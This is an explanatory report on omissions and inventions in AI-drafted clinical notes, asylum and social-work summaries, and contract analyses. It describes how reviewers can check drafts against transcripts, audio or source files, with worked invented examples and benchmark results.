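**The low share of omissions in the census.** Omissions made up only 23.1% of the findings in the census, compared with 54% to 86% of errors in earlier audits. This does not show that newer scribes omit less, because the panel upheld 24.6% of proposed fabrications but only 6.1% of proposed omissions. A model can check whether a statement has a basis by searching the transcript, but deciding whether a fact belonged in the note takes judgement, and a reviewer looking for a defensible reason to reject an omission can usually find one. When the team had a model examine 40 rejected omissions, the model attributed 17 rejections to the fact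 being unimportant and 10 to the fact appearing elsewhere in the note. A clinician who looked for one of those 10 facts under its usual heading might well have called it missing.

However, strict reviewing cannot explain the whole gap. Only 31.1% of the 1,295 errors proposed in the experiment were omissions, so the omission share would have been far below 54% even if the reviewers had upheld every proposed error. The rest of the difference must come from how the auditors searched, or from the products and consultations. Products clearly matter, since the same reviewers found omission shares of 83% and 54% for the two products Biro tested.

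The share of notes with omissions was about the same in the census (15.4%) as in the Davis pilot (18%). The studies used such different methods that this similarity may be a coincidence, but it is a good reason not to read 23.1% as evidence of a large improvement.

### Comparison with notes written by people

The census contains no notes written by clinicians, so it cannot show whether a scribe makes more mistakes than the person it replaces. Reddy and colleagues compared the two directly in a study published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026 (summarised in HealthDay, 2026). Eleven AI scribes and 18 people wrote notes from recordings of five standardised primary care cases, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap was widest for a case of back pain, where the human notes scored 43.8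 out of 50 and the AI notes scored 20.3. Across all the cases, the AI notes trailed the human notes most on thoroughness.

TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* describes what appears to be the same study, although it names a different journal. The recordings included background noise, speech muffled by face masks and speakers whose first language was not English, and the AI scribes performed less consistently than people under these conditions. The scores can't be converted into error rates because they measure general quality, and a poor score can reflect bad organisation as well as missing facts.

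Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, came closer to counting errors. Using recordings of 97 real visits from the scribe vendor Suki, they compared notes from Suki's software with notes that specialist physicians wrote from the same recordings. Two clinicians assessed each pair without knowing which note was the AI's. The clinicians reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. They also rated the AI notes as more thorough, the opposite of what Reddy's raters found, and preferred them overall by 47% to 39%.

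The authors all had ties to Suki, and they tested one product on recordings clear enough to transcribe, which may explain some of the contrast with Reddy's results. Still, about 20% of the notes written by specialist physicians, who had the recording available, contained something that a colleague judged to have no basis in the recording. Only one physician per specialty wrote these notes, so the figure reflects the habits of five people. They had also never met the patients, and doctors writing up their own clinics from memory might do better or worse.

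The companion paper to the census is mainly about whether LLM judges can detect omissions, but it also reports on errors in human notes. Fox and colleagues had models compare 98 clinician-written notes, including the 53 notes of mock consultations mentioned earlier, with their transcripts. The notes came from two public collections that researchers commonly use as the standard for judging AI notes. All 98 had material discrepancies, with an average of 10.7 per note in the British collection and 7.1 in the American one.

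This 100% and the census's 31.3% do not show that clinicians write worse notes than AI scribes, because the clinicians' notes did not go through the panel that rejected about nine in ten of the proposed errors in the AI notes. Under the lenient instruction, 96.5% of the AI notes in the experiment also had an error. The audit does show that a clinician's own note is an unreliable reference for checking an AI draft. A reviewer who relies on it may mark a true statement as invented because the clinician left it out.

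## How to check a clinical note against the consultation

Clinicians' own notes leave facts out too, so a reviewer has to compare an AI draft with the consultation itself. They can do this from memory, a transcript or an audio recording. The choice matters because each lacks something the others may contain.

NHS England published *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* in March 2026, according to HTN's *Ambient scribe technology guidance for healthcare and information governance professionals launches* (2026). The NHS England guidance tells clinicians to check every note "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review". They must correct any inaccuracy before the information enters the record. The advice on accuracy does not specify what to compare the note with or where to start.

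### The order of the checks

The following order is based on the audits of AI notes, in which omissions were usually the most common error and mistakes about allergies and medicines were among the most dangerous. No trial has tested this order.

1. Before opening the draft, write down the few facts that must be in it. These usually include the diagnosis, any allergy, any medicine started or stopped, the finding that decided the plan, and the symptoms that should bring the patient back.
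2. Open the draft and look for those facts. Then do a coverage check of the allergies, medicines and doses, negative findings, examination, diagnosis, plan and follow-up advice. Tick each statement in the draft that matches the source in every detail.
3. Do a support check on the statements that have no tick. Trace every number, name, date and examination finding to the source. Names include those of medicines and diseases as well as people.

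Writing the list first keeps the doctor's expectations independent of the draft. The coverage check comes before the support check because it also verifies many of the draft's statements. If the doctor has found the right dose of the right medicine in the draft, they don't need to check that statement again.

Specialties need to add their own checks. The checklist for dentists in *For the record* includes tooth identifiers, left and right, consent and units. The review also recommends restating key details aloud during the appointment and checking the patient's identity before pasting a note into the record, since even an accurate note can end up in the wrong patient's file.

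### Memory, transcript and audio

An AI scribe transcribes the consultation and then writes a note from the transcript. A reviewer who compares the two can find errors made in writing the note but will miss transcription errors that appear in both. *For the record* describes a speech-recognition system that changed the instructed wear time for an orthodontic facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. A note that repeated "ten minutes" would pass a check against that transcript.

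Some transcription errors change the meaning in a way that is not obvious on immediate inspection. *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies’ Speech-to-Text Function* puts these in a separate class. Software can also attribute correctly transcribed words to the wrong speaker. According to *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how scribes work, this can turn a clinician's question into something the patient reported, or a relative's illness into the patient's own. *For the record* reports that software often misrecognised or dropped "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be a patient's whole answer to a question about chest pain.

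The audio can settle most of these doubts, but listening to all of it takes as long as the consultation did. A practical compromise is to search the transcript first and play only the passages where one wrong word would matter, such as doses, negative answers and mentions of left or right. The reviewer should read or listen past the first mention of a fact, because speakers may correct themselves later.

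Memory is the only one of the three that includes what the doctor saw, felt and thought without saying it, but it fades. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) reports that the median physician signed a note almost a day after the edited text came back, and that the longest delay was 146 days. The study did not measure how much the physicians had forgotten by then. A recording may lengthen the delay. The law firm McDermott warns that busy clinicians who know one exists may put off finishing the note. Writing the short list straight after the consultation preserves some of what the doctor would otherwise forget, including findings that nobody spoke aloud.

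### What neither transcript nor audio contains

Patients often answer questions about their medicines by holding up the box. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* measured how much information a scribe misses when it has only audio. Ten Australian pharmacists worked in pairs, with one playing the patient and the other wearing smart glasses that recorded video. The researchers gave 100 of these simulated medication histories to the same AI model twice, once with the video and once with only the sound, and checked 2,160 items of information against a pharmacist's record.

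| Information | Correct with video | Correct with audio only |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine name | 98% | 80% |
| Strength and form | 97% | 28% |
| Dosing directions | 99% | 91% |
| Reason for taking it | 99% | 99% |
| All items, including patient details and clinical notes | 98% | 81% |

The model made 358 omissions with audio only, compared with 10 when it had the video. People seldom read aloud the strength printed on a box of tablets, but they have to say why they take them. A reviewer who replayed the whole audio recording would therefore still not find the missing strengths.

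The loss is probably smaller in an ordinary consultation than in the study. The researchers chose a task that depends on seeing things, and every simulation had medicine boxes on hand. They also refined the model's instructions using video recordings and reused them for audio, so better instructions might have improved the audio results. Notes drafted from video still need checking, because the model made 36 commission errors with it, such as recording a 145 mg tablet as 160 mg. The scribe supplied pictures of the packaging and a transcript for review, and the researchers could resolve all 10 of its omissions from these.

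A silent examination creates the same problem. *Virtual Scribing*, an article in Midwest Medical Edition, advises clinicians to "narrate their examinations" so that the findings reach the record. Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* that doctors' thinking also draws on earlier records, images and tacit knowledge, and that they voice only part of it in the conversation. For missing details like these, the reviewer needs the medicine box, the prescription record or their own memory.

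### How long the recording lasts

Clinicians can only check a note against a recording that still exists and that they are able to open. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a blog summary of an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports that most American healthcare institutions delete the transcript once the note is final, and that many never receive the audio at all. Published policies vary enormously:

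- EverHealth, a scribe vendor, deletes the audio as soon as the clinician finalises the note.
- Twofold, another vendor, never stores the audio but keeps the transcript until the user deletes it.
- UCLA Health keeps both for 14 days, and Microsoft keeps the files from its Dragon Copilot scribe for up to 90, according to Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?*
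- UCSF Health deletes all recordings within 30 days, a period that AAFP, the American family physicians' academy, calls "pretty standard".
- Heidi's *What is Data Storage in Healthcare?* offers organisations a choice of 1 to 90 days for transcripts.
- Commure keeps audio, transcripts and notes for six years.

With a product like Twofold's, nobody can ever check the transcript against the audio. A doctor using a product like EverHealth's has to check the audio before finalising the note, because it will be gone if a patient later disputes the note. Even when a product keeps recordings for a long time, clinicians may not be able to play them, so a practice should find out whether its clinicians can.

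Official guidance generally favours deleting consultation recordings and transcripts. NHS England says organisations could delete them once a professional has signed off the summary, unless they need them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. It suggests telling patients that the recording will be deleted after the clinician has checked the notes. In Canada, CMPA's *AI Scribes* (2023, revised December 2025) says most of the colleges regulating doctors do not generally address whether to keep these files. Quebec's college treats them as drafting aids to destroy once the entry is final.

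Privacy and legal exposure are both reasons to delete recordings and transcripts. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* raises the risk that a court or complaints body could request the transcript and find that it differs from the signed note. But Misrai and colleagues argue that deleting audio immediately makes it impossible to verify the transcript. They propose keeping the audio, with restricted access, until the clinician has validated the transcript or for a short fixed period of quality sampling. This seems a reasonable minimum, because an organisation that deletes every recording when the note is signed can't measure how many errors its reviewers miss.

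### Evidence from dictated notes

*For the record* supports human review by citing a study by Zhou and colleagues, in which such review reduced the share of speech-recognition notes with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. The study examined 217 notes dictated in 2016 by 144 physicians at two American health organisations, not notes produced by ambient scribes. Software converted the speech to text, a professional transcriptionist edited each text, and then the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own transcription of each recording and compared every version with it.

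| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist's edit | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| Signed by the physician | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists evidently heard the audio, since they marked words they could not make out. Zhou and colleagues do not report that the physicians replayed it. The number of faulty notes fell by 121 overall, and 106 of that drop came after the transcriptionists' edit, before the physicians saw the text. The physicians then roughly halved the remaining errors. However, they signed 16 notes that still contained the transcriptionist's visible mark for an unintelligible word, and in three of these the missing word was clinically significant.

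The results are encouraging for review against a recording, but they don't show how much the recording contributed, because no group of transcriptionists edited the same texts without audio. Some of the benefit might have come from having a careful professional read the texts. The researchers also consulted the transcriptionists' versions when making their reference transcriptions, which may have hidden some of the transcriptionists' mistakes.

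Dictation is also easier to check than conversation. Nearly every dictated word belongs in the note, so a listener can follow the text and notice when a word is missing. Even so, the words "as needed" were missing from one note's instruction to take oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours, and neither reviewer restored them. With an ambient note, the listener has to judge whether each omission matters. The fall to 7.8% therefore can't be used to predict what a doctor will achieve by reading an ambient draft alone.

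### A 25-fact example

In this invented consultation, a man sees his doctor about a cough, and his wife comes with him. The doctor learns or decides 25 things that belong in the note:

- **History:** (1) dry cough for six weeks, (2) worse at night, (3) no blood, (4) no fever, (5) no weight loss, (6) no breathlessness, (7) smoked for 13 years, (8) stopped in 2010.
- **Medicines and allergies:** (9) takes ramipril for blood pressure, (10) started it two months ago, (11) takes atorvastatin, (12) 40 mg, (13) takes ibuprofen most days for a sore knee, (14) trimethoprim gives him a rash.
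- **Examination:** (15) blood pressure 138/84, (16) chest clear, (17) no ankle swelling.
- **Diagnosis and plan:** (18) ramipril is probably causing the cough, (19) stop it, (20) start losartan 50 mg once a day, (21) chest X-ray this week, (22) kidney blood test in two weeks, (23) paracetamol for the knee, (24) review in four weeks, (25) return sooner if he coughs blood or becomes breathless.

Nobody says facts 12 and 17 aloud. The man holds up the atorvastatin box, and the doctor looks at his ankles without commenting. His wife mentions that she has had asthma since childhood. The scribe, working from audio, drafts this note:

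- Dry cough for six weeks, worse at night. No haemoptysis, fever, weight loss or breathlessness.
- Smoked for 30 years, stopped in 2010. History of asthma.
- Takes ramipril for blood pressure (started two months ago) and atorvastatin. Allergy: trimethoprim (rash).
- BP 138/84. Chest clear. Throat normal.
- Cough probably due to ramipril. Stop ramipril, start losartan 50 mg once daily.
- Chest X-ray this week. Kidney function in two weeks. Paracetamol for knee pain.
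- Review in four weeks, or sooner if haemoptysis or breathlessness.

The draft makes 24 statements, counted in the same way as the facts. Doing full coverage and support checks separately would take 25 + 24 = 49 comparisons, while the procedure above takes 26. Its coverage check compares 21 facts (3 to 6 and 9 to 25) with the draft. Eighteen match statements in the draft, which are ticked, and three are missing. Of the six statements without a tick, five need a support check because they contain a number, name, date or examination finding. The sixth, "worse at night", is left unchecked.

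The draft has six errors, more than most, and whether the reviewer finds them depends on the source:

| Error | From memory | From the transcript | From the audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen missing | If the doctor remembers it | Yes | Yes |
| "Throat normal" invented | If the doctor remembers not looking | Yes, nobody mentions the throat | Yes |
| 13 years of smoking became 30 | If the doctor remembers the number | No, the software misheard it | Yes |
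| Wife's asthma given to the patient | If the doctor remembers who spoke | No, the software named the wrong speaker | Yes |
| Atorvastatin strength missing | If the doctor remembers the box | No | No |
| Normal ankles missing | If the doctor remembers looking | No | No |

A careful reviewer would find two of the six errors with the transcript and four with the audio. A doctor with perfect recall would find all six, but one who signs the note the next evening might find none. The omission of ibuprofen matters because taking it with losartan can damage the kidneys, and a reviewer can catch this omission from the transcript alone. If the software never stored the audio, the doctor's best remaining way to check the smoking history and the asthma is to ask the patient.

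## How to check a summary of a long record or case file

Unlike the doctor in the cough example, someone reviewing a summary of a long file usually has no memory of the source to check it against. The file may be a hospital record summarized as a hospital course (the part of a discharge summary that describes the stay), an asylum interview, a social-work record, or a deposition, which is a witness's sworn testimony before trial. Checking fully for omissions would mean reading everything the summary was meant to replace, so most reviewers have to rely on partial checks, listed here roughly from least to most work.

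| Check | What the reviewer reads | What can remain undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Support check through page references | The cited pages | Omissions, and corrections elsewhere in the file |
| Fact list for the categories that decide the case | Passages found by searching for each listed fact | Facts not on the list, and passages the search misses |
| Full reading of selected documents | Those documents | Omissions from all the other documents |
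| Comparison of two independent summaries | Both summaries, and the file where they differ | Omissions and mistakes that both share |
| Full check of a random sample | Whole files chosen at random | Errors in every file outside the sample |

### The five checks on a 300-page file

In this invented case, a homeowner is suing a builder over a leaking roof. The builder's new lawyer has a 300-page file of 60 documents and a two-page AI summary of it. The summary contains 40 statements, each followed by a page number. Page 212 of the file is a letter in which the homeowner accepts $6,000 from the builder "in full settlement of all complaints about the roof". The letter would probably end the claim, but the summary does not mention it.

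The lawyer first looks up every page reference. All 40 statements are true, including "The builder paid the homeowner $6,000 in March (p. 198)", which comes from a bank statement. The support check has ruled out inventions, but the lawyer has looked only at the pages that the summary cites, and page 212 is not one of them. The lawyer can also miss a correction that appears on an uncited page. For example, a deposition summary might accurately cite page 40 for an answer that the witness withdrew on page 95.

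The references do show which documents the summary never cites. Here there are 36, including the letter. Opening each one just long enough to see what it is takes much less time than reading the whole file.

Before opening the summary, the lawyer lists the facts that usually decide a claim like this: the contract terms, the date the leak appeared, its cause, the cost of repair, the time limit for suing and any earlier settlement. The summary mentions no settlement, so the lawyer searches the file for one. Searching for "settlement" finds the letter on page 212 if the scan has searchable text. The search would fail if the letter were handwritten or said "this closes the matter" instead.

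The fact list depends on the type of file. For a hospital stay, it would include diagnoses, procedures, allergies, medicines started or stopped, and pending test results. For an asylum claim, it would include whom the applicant fears and why, what happened and when, and whether they could live safely elsewhere in their country. For a social-work record, it would include incidents of harm, who lives in the home, and what the person wants. Like a template, the list can miss an unusual fact.

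Reading selected documents in full can reveal such a fact. Suppose the lawyer reads the contract, the court papers and both engineers' reports, 85 pages in all. Any omission from those pages is fairly easy to see. But selecting documents by their labels misses the homeowner's letter, because it came with a receipt and someone filed it among the invoices. The lawyer would do better to include any uncited document that carries a signature or records an agreement.

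A second AI summary is easy to produce, but the lawyer has to check each difference between the two summaries against the file. Suppose each system has a 20% chance of omitting the letter. If their omissions were independent, the second summary would mention the letter in 80% of the cases where the first left it out. But both systems may omit the letter for the same reason, such as its position among the invoices. If the second system omits it 60% of the time when the first does, the comparison reveals only 40% of the first system's omissions. Using a different model and different instructions may help. Asking a colleague to write the second summary from the file is safer, but the colleague has to read all 300 pages.

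Random checks are little help with a single file. Reading 30 random pages would give the lawyer a 10% chance of seeing page 212. Random checks are more useful to an office that produces many summaries and wants to know how often those summaries fail. If the office fully checks 60 random summaries and finds no serious omission, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of its summaries have one. This assumes that the checkers notice every serious omission, which the study by Bedi's group gives reason to doubt.

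For a single file, a reviewer can sensibly write the fact list first, check the references for the most important statements, look through the uncited documents, and then read in full any that could settle the case. A reviewer who did this would have found the letter in the example, but could still miss a decisive sentence in the middle of a long, dull document.

Some files are too large even for that. According to *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, an average British fraud case contains over 4 million documents. At one minute per document, a person working 1,700 hours a year would need about 39 years to read them. The Home Office plans to let police use AI to sort and summarise such material. Checking a random sample of the documents the software set aside would reduce the risk of missing something but not remove it.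 If investigators read 3,000 of them and found none that mattered, up to about 0.1% could still matter, or as many as 4,000 in a set of 4 million.

### Asylum summaries at the Home Office

The Home Office has also tested AI summaries of asylum interviews, whose transcripts can exceed 50 pages. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week pilots in 2024, in which decision-makers logged 334 cases with the tool and a comparison group logged 95 without it. Technical specialists checked every summary before anyone used it and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or had missing information. Staff processed those cases in the usual way.

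Decision-makers with a summary reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. But the evaluation does not report how long the specialists spent checking, so this figure overstates the net saving by an unknown amount. If each check took 23 minutes, the department would have saved no staff time. The decision-makers also recorded their own times, and the Home Office chose the two participating units because they were available.

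The designers left page references out of the summaries to keep the pilot technically simple, and some decision-makers said they saved little time as a result. Of the 26 people who answered the survey after the first pilot, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. About six were not fully confident in the summaries, even though the specialists had already removed the ones they considered faulty.

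A second tool in the trials answered questions about conditions in asylum seekers' home countries and did give references. Its users saved an average of 37 minutes per case but still had to open the full policy document before relying on an answer.

The Home Office sampled cases from both groups and found no effect on the quality of decisions. But the sampling used Calibre, its system for recording quality checks, and those checks are unreliable enough that they could easily miss a modest effect. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, reports that when senior caseworkers reviewed the work of the specialists who assess decisions, only 38% of the reviews were satisfactory in the year to October 2025. The result was even worse the year before, when the summary pilots took place.

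Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that all asylum caseworkers received the summary tool in April 2026. The group campaigns against AI in immigration decisions and wants the Home Office to suspend the tool. Specialists no longer check every summary. They checked 203 between April and July, and 22% failed, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. At a second review, 30 of 56 summaries failed, or 15% of the original 203.

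These rates are not directly comparable with the pilot's 9%, because the criteria appear to have changed. According to a Home Office reply to a freedom of information request, quoted in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), a summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a low score for consistency. They also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a poor score on that criterion alone cannot fail it. The 22% failure rate may therefore miss many omissions. The published counts of 139 passes and 45 failures also leave 19 of the 203 summaries unexplained.

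Open Rights Group objects that the specialists checked only about 0.3% of the summaries, but the precision of the estimated failure rate depends much more on the sample's size than on its share of the total. If the 203 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the first-stage failure rate would be about 17% to 28%. The low share matters because nobody has checked the other summaries in this way. The group estimates that the Home Office processed 70,000 cases in those four months. If each had one summary, a failure rate of 15% to 22% would mean roughly 10,000 to 15,000 faulty summaries. According to Illingworth, caseworkers reported seven bad summaries to the reporting inbox in four months.

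The main safeguard is the caseworker. In an answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, a minister said decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays that the Home Office gave WIRED a similar reply in October 2026 and said it had committed to publishing updated evaluations.

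Illingworth argues that the rule conflicts with the claimed saving, because the 23 minutes saved had been spent on the transcript. This is partly right, but decision-makers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher, so some of the saving may have come from not rereading a transcript they already knew. The evaluation does not separate that from time saved by skipping pages on a first reading. A caseworker who reads the transcript first and uses the summary as a reminder may notice what is missing, but one who starts with the summary and skims the transcript is much closer to reading only the draft.

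Omissions can also go unnoticed in a later check that relies on a summary. Judges hearing immigration appeals may use Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to summarise bundles of evidence and build timelines, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. They may also use it to compare a decision with the evidence and summaries of the parties' arguments, and to list anything the decision leaves out. If a summary omits an argument, comparing the decision with that summary will not reveal that the judge failed to address the argument.

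### Social-work records

Most published evidence on AI-drafted social-work records comes from interviews, which cannot show how many drafts are wrong. In February 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published a study of AI tools that transcribe social workers' meetings and draft their case notes. It interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities, whose views on accuracy and oversight varied, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*. Many valued the time saved, but the institute called evaluation of the tools "limited and light-touch". The interviews show that social workers check AI drafts in different conditions and with different expectations.

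In *Scribe and prejudice?*, written for the institute, Parker (2026) says that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with people, but that poorly reviewed outputs could have serious consequences. BASW's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the institute's warning that social workers themselves could face professional or legal repercussions for errors in AI case notes.

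The researchers were also concerned about biased summaries and, according to Social Work Today, pointed to a study of long-term care records. Bias is hard to find by checking one summary at a time. Suppose a system tends to mention when men can't wash themselves but not when women can't. Every statement may be true, and each omission may look like reasonable brevity. An authority would have to compare many summaries to find the pattern, or summarise the same record twice, changing only the person's sex.

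### How an error in one note enters later summaries

AI case notes and clinical notes become part of the record that later summaries condense. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, a preprint from November, tested what happens when one of those notes contains an unsupported diagnosis. They used records of 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a database of critical-care patients that predates AI-written notes, and created the errors themselves:

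1. One model reworded a passage from a note without changing its meaning. This version was the control.
2. The model then added a diagnosis that appeared nowhere in the record, worded as a possibility.
3. A second model wrote a hospital-course summary from each version of the record.
4. The researchers counted the error as carried forward if the diagnosis appeared in the summary of the altered record but not in the control summary.

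The main summarising model carried forward into its summaries 24.6% of the added diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness and 16.1% of those that rarely do, though the difference was not statistically significant. Across all six models tested this way, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The two models with the highest accuracy ratings on the original records carried forward the most added diagnoses, so a better summariser is not necessarily safer here. The overall quality scores of the main model's summaries did not detectably change, so an office tracking only those scores would probably not notice the problem.

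The models had instructions to preserve any uncertainty in the notes, and they nearly always did, presenting the possible diagnosis as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases. In a sense, the summaries were faithful, because the record did say that the diagnosis was possible. A reviewer who checked only the cited note would therefore find that it supported the summary.

The experiment shows what can happen after an unsupported diagnosis enters a record, but not how often AI scribes put one there. Its errors were also somewhat artificial. The researchers chose diagnoses using billing codes, and a clinician on the team who reviewed 24 of the additions judged only 14 to be unsupported possibilities. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and he thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The team deliberately selected equal numbers of cases in which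 the software had and had not found the error carried forward, so seven in 14 is not an estimate of the usual rate.

Liu and colleagues also tested records padded with accurate-looking AI summaries of earlier notes. When these made up a quarter of the record, the share of claims in the new summary that matched the clinician's own was 3.7 percentage points lower than when the same amount of padding was copied from human notes. Having a model reword the copied text made little difference, so the content of the AI summaries seems to matter more than their style. The overall effect was modest, about half the variation between repeated runs of the same model.

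To catch an inherited error, a reviewer has to trace an important statement back to its first appearance and check what it was based on. For a diagnosis, that might be a scan, an examination or a doctor's stated reasoning. If five notes mention "possible heart failure" but the phrase in four of them was copied from the first, they count as one piece of evidence. In a social-work file, "history of violence" might appear in every report for three years but come from one anonymous phone call that nobody confirmed. The reviewer should have the original note corrected as well as the summary, or the next summary may repeat the error.

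## How to check a contract analysis for missed terms

A contract has clearer limits than a patient record or a case file, because the signed text, with its schedules and amendments, sets out most of what each party may and must do. The difficulty is often the number of contracts. A company that buys a competitor might take over 2,600 customer contracts and need to know which customers can leave when ownership changes. Its lawyers could give all the contracts to an AI tool and get back a table with a row for each contract and a column for each question.

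Someone checking that table has to answer three questions. Did the tool find every clause of the kind the lawyers asked for? Did it report the terms correctly, including conditions such as one that lets the customer leave only if the buyer is a competitor? Did it flag contracts that lack a protection the client needs? A missing protection can be very expensive. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) cites *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, where the contract had no waiver of consequential damages (indirect losses such as lost profits). The resulting liability was $14.5 million, more than twenty times the contract's fee.

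### Why "no such clause" is the hardest answer to check

When the tool quotes a clause, the reviewer can find the quotation in the contract and read the text around it. If the tool reports that the contract has no such clause, there is no passage to look up, so the reviewer has to read the whole contract to be sure.

Even a careful reader can overlook a term, because it may be far from the heading where a lawyer would expect it. Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Good Clauses*, note that relevant information may be in clauses, schedules, exhibits or definitions spread over many pages. These invented examples show how that happens:

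| Where the term is | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | Clause 12 lets the customer terminate after an "Exit Event". Only the definitions on page 3 show that this includes a sale of the supplier. |
| Schedule | The main agreement has no limit on liability, but a schedule on service levels makes small refunds the customer's only remedy. |
| Amendment | A two-page letter signed three years later requires the customer's consent to any new owner. |
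| Cross-reference | Clause 20 treats a merger as an assignment under clause 14, and clause 14 forbids assignment without consent. |

Unusual wording can also hide a term. Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report* (February 2025) tested whether four legal AI tools and a group of lawyers could extract any "most favored nation" clause from a services contract. This type of clause promises a customer treatment at least as good as other customers get. The contract never used the phrase, but a paragraph about staffing promised access to personnel "no less favorable than what it provides any other customer". The lawyers and one tool found it. Two tools reported no relevant clause, and the fourth extracted an irrelevant one. In *‘Missed-MFN-Gate’ and AI Contract Review*, Waisberg (2025), who runs a competing company, called the clause "pretty standard" and the result troubling.

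A correct quotation can also hide an omission. When Vals AI asked for all the text disclaiming warranties in a contract with three such clauses, every tool found only one or two. A reviewer would see a genuine quotation and could easily stop checking.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to misses when a clause is rare. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (Tekin, 2026) tested an older, much smaller language model on 102 contracts, only one of which required a software supplier to deposit its source code with a third party. The model found no such requirement in any of them, so it was right about 101 contracts but missed the only one that had it.

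### Tests of AI on contract review

Most of the published tests use CUAD (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), a collection of 510 commercial contracts with more than 13,000 expert annotations covering 41 types of clause. For each contract and clause type, the annotations show either the relevant passages or that the contract has none, so researchers can count false "no such clause" answers.

*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave 19 models from around mid-2025 the full text of 102 CUAD contracts and asked about each clause type. A model that found nothing had to answer "no related clause". Gemini 2.5 Pro gave that answer wrongly in 1.1% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in 2.5%, GPT 4.1 in 7.1% and one version of the open model Qwen3 8B in 30.6%. These percentages appear to be shares of the questions where a clause existed, since only 30% of all the questions had one.

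A tool that always quotes something can never give a false "no related clause" answer. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had a zero rate of these false answers but scored only 0.188 on a measure of overall correctness where 1 is perfect. The averages also hide weak spots, since GPT 4.1 mini had the best overall score but scored close to zero on clauses about uncapped liability and on the notice needed to stop a renewal.

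In *LegalHalluLens*, Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) ran four models three times on all 510 contracts. The first two columns of figures below are theirs. The last is calculated from them and shows how often a "no" is wrong, which is what a reviewer looking at a "no" needs to know, rather than how often the tool misses an existing clause.

| Model | Existing clauses reported as absent | Absent clauses reported as present | "No such clause" answers that were wrong |
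|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5% | 19.1% | About 3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.8% | 13.4% | About 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6% | 11.8% | About 6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.0% | 7.7% | About 8% |

The published accuracy figures imply that a clause existed for about 32% of the questions. For GPT-5.2, the calculation is then:

P(clause exists, given "no") = (0.32 × 0.116) / (0.32 × 0.116 + 0.68 × 0.882) ≈ 0.058

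The share of "no" answers that are wrong depends heavily on how common the clause is. If 80% of a company's contracts had the clause and the error rates stayed the same, that share would be about 34%. A reviewer should therefore be most suspicious of a "no" about a clause that the type of contract usually has. Error rates also vary by type of clause. Llama 3.3 70B missed 52.8% of the clauses about numbers, a group that includes liability caps.

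In the table, the model that missed the fewest clauses also wrongly reported the most, and the reverse was true of the model that missed the most. For a search like the one in the company purchase, wrongly reported clauses are the lesser problem, because a reviewer can open each one and reject it.

Yadav and Gurugubelli also had a language model compare each extracted clause with the expert annotation, and it judged 51% to 57% of the clauses wrong. No human validated those judgements, and the judge had to mark an answer wrong if it lacked any exception or condition, so a lawyer might have accepted many of these answers. The differences between clause types are more useful than the overall rate. The judge rejected 65% to 74% of the answers about amounts and obligations but only 29% to 35% of those about dates. Among the rejected answers, Qwen3-32B more often left conditions out and GPT-5.2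 more often added them. Leaving "within 50 miles" out of a promise not to compete, for example, makes a limited restriction look unlimited.

Having software check its own work mainly reduced the number of clauses it wrongly reported as present. On 120 of the contracts, several copies of a Gemma 4 model challenged and defended each extraction. False reports fell from 524 to 287, but the share of existing clauses that the system missed fell only from 15.8% to 14.4%, and the number of clauses with wrong terms went from 642 to 641.

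Tests outside CUAD are smaller or come from vendors. Lincoln and colleagues at Onit, which sells contract software, compared the company's model with five leading ones on 24 contracts with 508 labelled facts. The five, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, correctly returned 85.5% to 90.2% of those facts. However, the company chose contracts that seemed to contain at least 22 of the 26 items it asked about, so the models had few chances to correctly answer "no such clause".

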